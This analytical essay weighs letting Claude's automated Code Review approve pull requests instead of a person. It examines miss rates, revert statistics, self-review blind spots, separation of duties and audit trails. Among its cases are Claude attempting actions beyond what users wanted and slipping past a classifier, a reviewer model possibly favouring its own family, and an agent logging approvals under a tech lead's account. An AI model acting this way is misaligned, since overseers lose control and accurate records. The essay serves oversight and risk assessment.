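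For an approval policy, missed bugs matter more than false alarms. How often a missed bug gets merged depends heavily on how many changes contain bugs to begin with. Suppose four of every 100 routine changes contain a serious bug, and Code Review finds three of the four. Claude then approves the other 97 changes, one of them bad. If the same policy also covered riskier work, where 20 of every 100 changes had a serious bug, and Code Review still found three-quarters of them, Claude would approve 85 changes, five of them bad. The same reviewer may therefore be good enough for one kind of change and far too weak for another.

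A team can measure this on its own code by running Code Review on old pull requests that caused trouble. Yang and colleagues recommend building such a test. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the Claude Code team already has one, and that the team turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer that doesn't raise the score.

### The Claude Code team's results

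The best-known evidence that a team can safely reduce human review is still Wang's figures for the Claude Code team. From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that was reverted fell by over 40%.

The share of merged pull requests that are reverted can fall even as the number rises. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%, it reverted 60. The rate is much better, but customers would have encountered 10 more bad changes than in June.

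The share of reverts also leaves out some failures. Wang describes other ways of dealing with a bad change, such as switching off the feature or merging a further fix, and neither is a revert. The share could fall just because agents split work into smaller pull requests. When the team published its figures in mid-October, there had also been little time for problems with the September changes to appear.

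Even if quality improved as much as the figures suggest, the figures can't show that approval by a model was the cause. They cover one team, with no comparison group, and the models were improving over the same months. Besides its extensive automated review and testing, the team has a separate security review, gradual releases and quick ways to undo mistakes. A team that copied only the automatic approvals would remove a check without having the safeguards that make removing it less dangerous.

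The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Billing code, the program's automatic updater and CI files still need a human reviewer, according to paddo.

The number of merged pull requests is also a rough measure of what the team achieved, because one feature can take a single pull request or twelve. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* calls pull requests alone "an incomplete measure of developer velocity", though the company finds them a close proxy for what engineering teams care about.

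The results are still a good reason for another team to run a trial, with its own figures from before and after.

### Changes that only look routine

Code Review misses some bugs, so the argument for letting its approval replace a person's depends on limiting its approvals to changes that rarely contain serious bugs. A policy has to identify those changes by their paths, their size or a model's answer, which is hard, as some of Anthropic's own mistakes show.

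In one case from the launch of Code Review, an engineer made a one-line change to a production service. It looked like a change that would usually get quick approval, but it would have broken authentication. Code Review flagged it as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. The case supports automated review, but it also shows the risk of basing approval policies on the number of changed lines, since such a policy would have treated this change as routine.

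Another mistake got through in April, when Anthropic added a sentence to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The sentence told the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words or fewer. InfoQ reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. Broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. A code reviewer would have had no bug to find, since the instruction was clear and worked as intended. A model or a person reading the changed lines would probably have seen just an edit to some text.

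Both changes were small but had large effects elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that agents have more trouble with bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code, and a policy based on paths can miss the same connections. The rounding change in `lib/currency.py` could therefore get past both the policy and Code Review, which would have to work out that refunds depend on that file. The estimate of one bad change in 97 approvals assumes that the policy sorts changes correctly, so the real rate could be higher.

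A classifier may recognise such a change, but Anthropic's results with auto mode suggest some caution. Auto mode's classifier let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Judging pull requests is a different task from judging commands, but a classifier could make a similar mistake there. For instance, it might detect that a change affects billing but accept the description's claim that the change is harmless. This risk is part of the case for Mawer's one-way rule on classifiers.

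The premise is most plausible for changes whose effects can't spread far. Fixing a typo in a folder of internal notes is routine because nothing else depends on that folder.

### What a reviewer does besides finding bugs

Even if a reviewer found every bug, someone would still have to judge whether the team wants the change. Suppose a developer adds a button that lets customers download their full transaction history. The code works and the tests pass, but a colleague from support knows that the company removed a similar button last year because fraudsters used it. Code Review would not have this information unless someone had written it down in the repository.

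Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends making that decision earlier. A product owner accepts a written description of the change's purpose, and an engineer approves a plan before Claude writes any code. Reviewers can then compare the finished change with the plan. This arrangement is sensible, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do exercise judgment at that stage. But many small changes never have a written plan, and those are the changes a team is most likely to let Claude approve.

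Review also spreads knowledge. Osmani points out that teams used to learn how a system fits together by reading each other's changes, though nobody planned it that way. Wang gives shared understanding as one of the two purposes of code review. On the Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code, that understanding has declined. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

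How much this matters depends on the team. Nobody needs to know about every corrected typo, but if Claude approves 200 small changes to a payment service over six months, an engineer called at night about a failed payment may be looking at code that nobody on the team has read. She can ask Claude to explain it, which is often quick and effective, but she will still have trouble telling whether the explanation is right.

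Claude also can't answer for an approval as a colleague can. If a change causes an outage, a colleague who approved it can explain what they checked and may be more careful next time. The playbook says that people remain accountable for every decision that requires judgment, and Wang's account has a section called "You land it, you own it". On that principle, the person who merges a change is responsible for it, whoever approved it.

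That works when a developer merges her own change. It works less well when a bot opens a pull request, Claude approves it and GitHub merges it automatically. Then the only people who made a decision are those who wrote and approved the policy, perhaps a year earlier. A team that allows such merges should name someone responsible for the policy, so that it's clear who has to act when it turns out to be wrong.

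### One model on both sides of a review

Claude can now write a change, review it, fix any problems it finds and approve the result. One objection is that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the author.

paddo, a developer who writes about AI coding, makes this objection to Anthropic's own process. Several Claude agents look for bugs there and others vote on the findings, but if Claude has a blind spot, five Claudes will share it. paddo's tests on real changes from a production repository show how consistent a model's mistakes can be. Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction on another task in all four attempts, although Claude Sonnet followed it in each of 80. These tests involved writing code, but a model that keeps making a mistake may also fail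 to notice it in someone else's work.

paddo's logs contain more direct evidence about review. In 51 cases, a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had already done so. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs counted a refund twice after the payment service Stripe had timed out. Two different models noticed it independently.

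The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and developers had sometimes added commits between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were introduced after the first one. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 cases were in a single large pull request. The logs also don't include a second review by Claude, which would be needed to settle the question because any further review might find something new, whichever model does it.

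A model can catch some of its own mistakes. Pereira and colleagues had each of their four models criticise and revise its own review. The revised reviews found more of the known bugs for every model, although the improvement was sometimes too small to rule out chance. So Claude's review of Claude's code is worth having, but it provides less independent assurance than the number of agents suggests.

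Repeating the same review doesn't solve the problem. One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds in one night. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

A model may also be too generous to its own work. When Yang and colleagues used models as judges, they took a majority vote among models from three companies, partly because a judge may favour models from its own family. The size of any such bias in Code Review is uncertain.

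Claude's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. When Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier, it hid Claude's own messages from the classifier so that Claude's arguments couldn't lead it to a bad decision. Showing it those messages, together with the output of Claude's tools, made its results worse. A code reviewer, however, usually sees the author's explanation, and Yang and colleagues found cases in which agents trusted a misleading description or comment. If Claude misunderstands a task and writes a confident description of the change, a reviewer who reads it may repeat the misunderstanding.

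### Separation of duties

Auditors can also object on the grounds of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to carry out a sensitive action alone. It guards against dishonesty as well as mistakes, because a developer who wants to redirect customers' payments would need a colleague to approve the change. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires that when a company reviews code by hand, the reviewer is someone other than the author.

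If a developer asks Claude for a change, Claude approves it and she merges it, she is the only person involved, though the approval may appear to meet such a requirement because `claude[bot]` is a separate account. Claude might notice malicious code, but she can try different wordings until the change passes, and she doesn't have to persuade or bribe a second person. An approval from another company's model has the same limitation.

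Whether an auditor would accept Claude's approval depends on the standard and on how the company has described its controls. The playbook argues that the commit history can serve as an audit trail, since it records who asked for a change, what the agent produced and who approved it. That history helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that a second person reviews the change before it is merged. The playbook keeps human review for regulated and critical code. A company that has promised its auditors a second reviewer should ask them before it lets Claude approve anything that promise covers.

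The record also has to be accurate. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at a financial start-up called Bashi AI. Manji examined 263 merges that had needed a second person. In 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's GitHub account. GitHub recorded each of these approvals as Manji's, and Manji had kept no record of which approvals Manji had made personally.

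Claude Approvals handles this better, because its reviews appear under its own name and never count as a required human approval. But it can't stop a developer from telling an agent to approve a colleague's pull request through her own account. GitHub would show a person's approval, and the policy would presumably count it as one. The article recommends giving agents separate identities and preventing them from changing the branch rules. A team that relies on human approvals needs at least a clear rule against letting an agent approve in someone's name.

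### Keeping a person or adding another model

The simplest response to these objections is to require a person's approval. A seat that excludes the author brings in someone else who can judge the purpose of a change, learn from it and share responsibility for it. But the change then has to wait for that person, which Claude's approval was meant to avoid, so teams will want to require such a seat only where it matters.

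Vatsal Bhatt, engineering director at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, says on Anthropic's product page that Code Review has often caught real issues before a human reviewer reached the pull request, and that PR Steward helped contributors fix them. He says the team keeps a person involved, who now spends their time on "the changes that need it", but he doesn't say whether a person still approves every change. Anthropic also chose the quotation for a page that sells the product. Even so, TELUS credits the tools only with preparing changes for reviewers, not with replacing them. The other customer on the page, the car retailer Carvana, comments only on PR Steward.

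The other common suggestion is to use different models for writing and reviewing. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, has gone further than most and stopped reading code, but still wants a second family of models to review it. A team could have OpenAI's Codex write a change and Claude review it, or add a reviewer from another company to the changes Claude writes. This is cheap and, judging by paddo's logs, finds real bugs. But about a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so someone or something has to check them. In one of paddo's tests, no model from any company got the change right.

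A second model helps most with shared blind spots. It has no more information than the first about why the company removed a button last year, and it can't take responsibility for restoring the button. For code that handles money or account access, a second model is useful alongside a human reviewer but can't replace one.

Early reactions from developers are similar. GYIBB's *Claude Ship Review (2026)* (2026), an automated digest of about 20 comments, classes 35% as negative and 12% as positive. The commenter with the most votes warns that the downsides of AI-driven development appear "three months later", after the first figures have looked good. One developer who had built a similar system is starting to think that AI should merge only simple changes. Another likes the idea of writing code with OpenAI's models and reviewing it with Claude. Twenty comments from the days around a launch are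 weak evidence of what developers in general think, and few of the commenters can have used the product for long.

Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee an independent judgment either. In the controlled experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, AI-generated reviews drew the experts' attention to the issues the AI had raised. A reviewer who finds three comments from Claude on a pull request may check only those three and approve. For the few changes where a second opinion really matters, the reviewer can read the code before Claude's comments.
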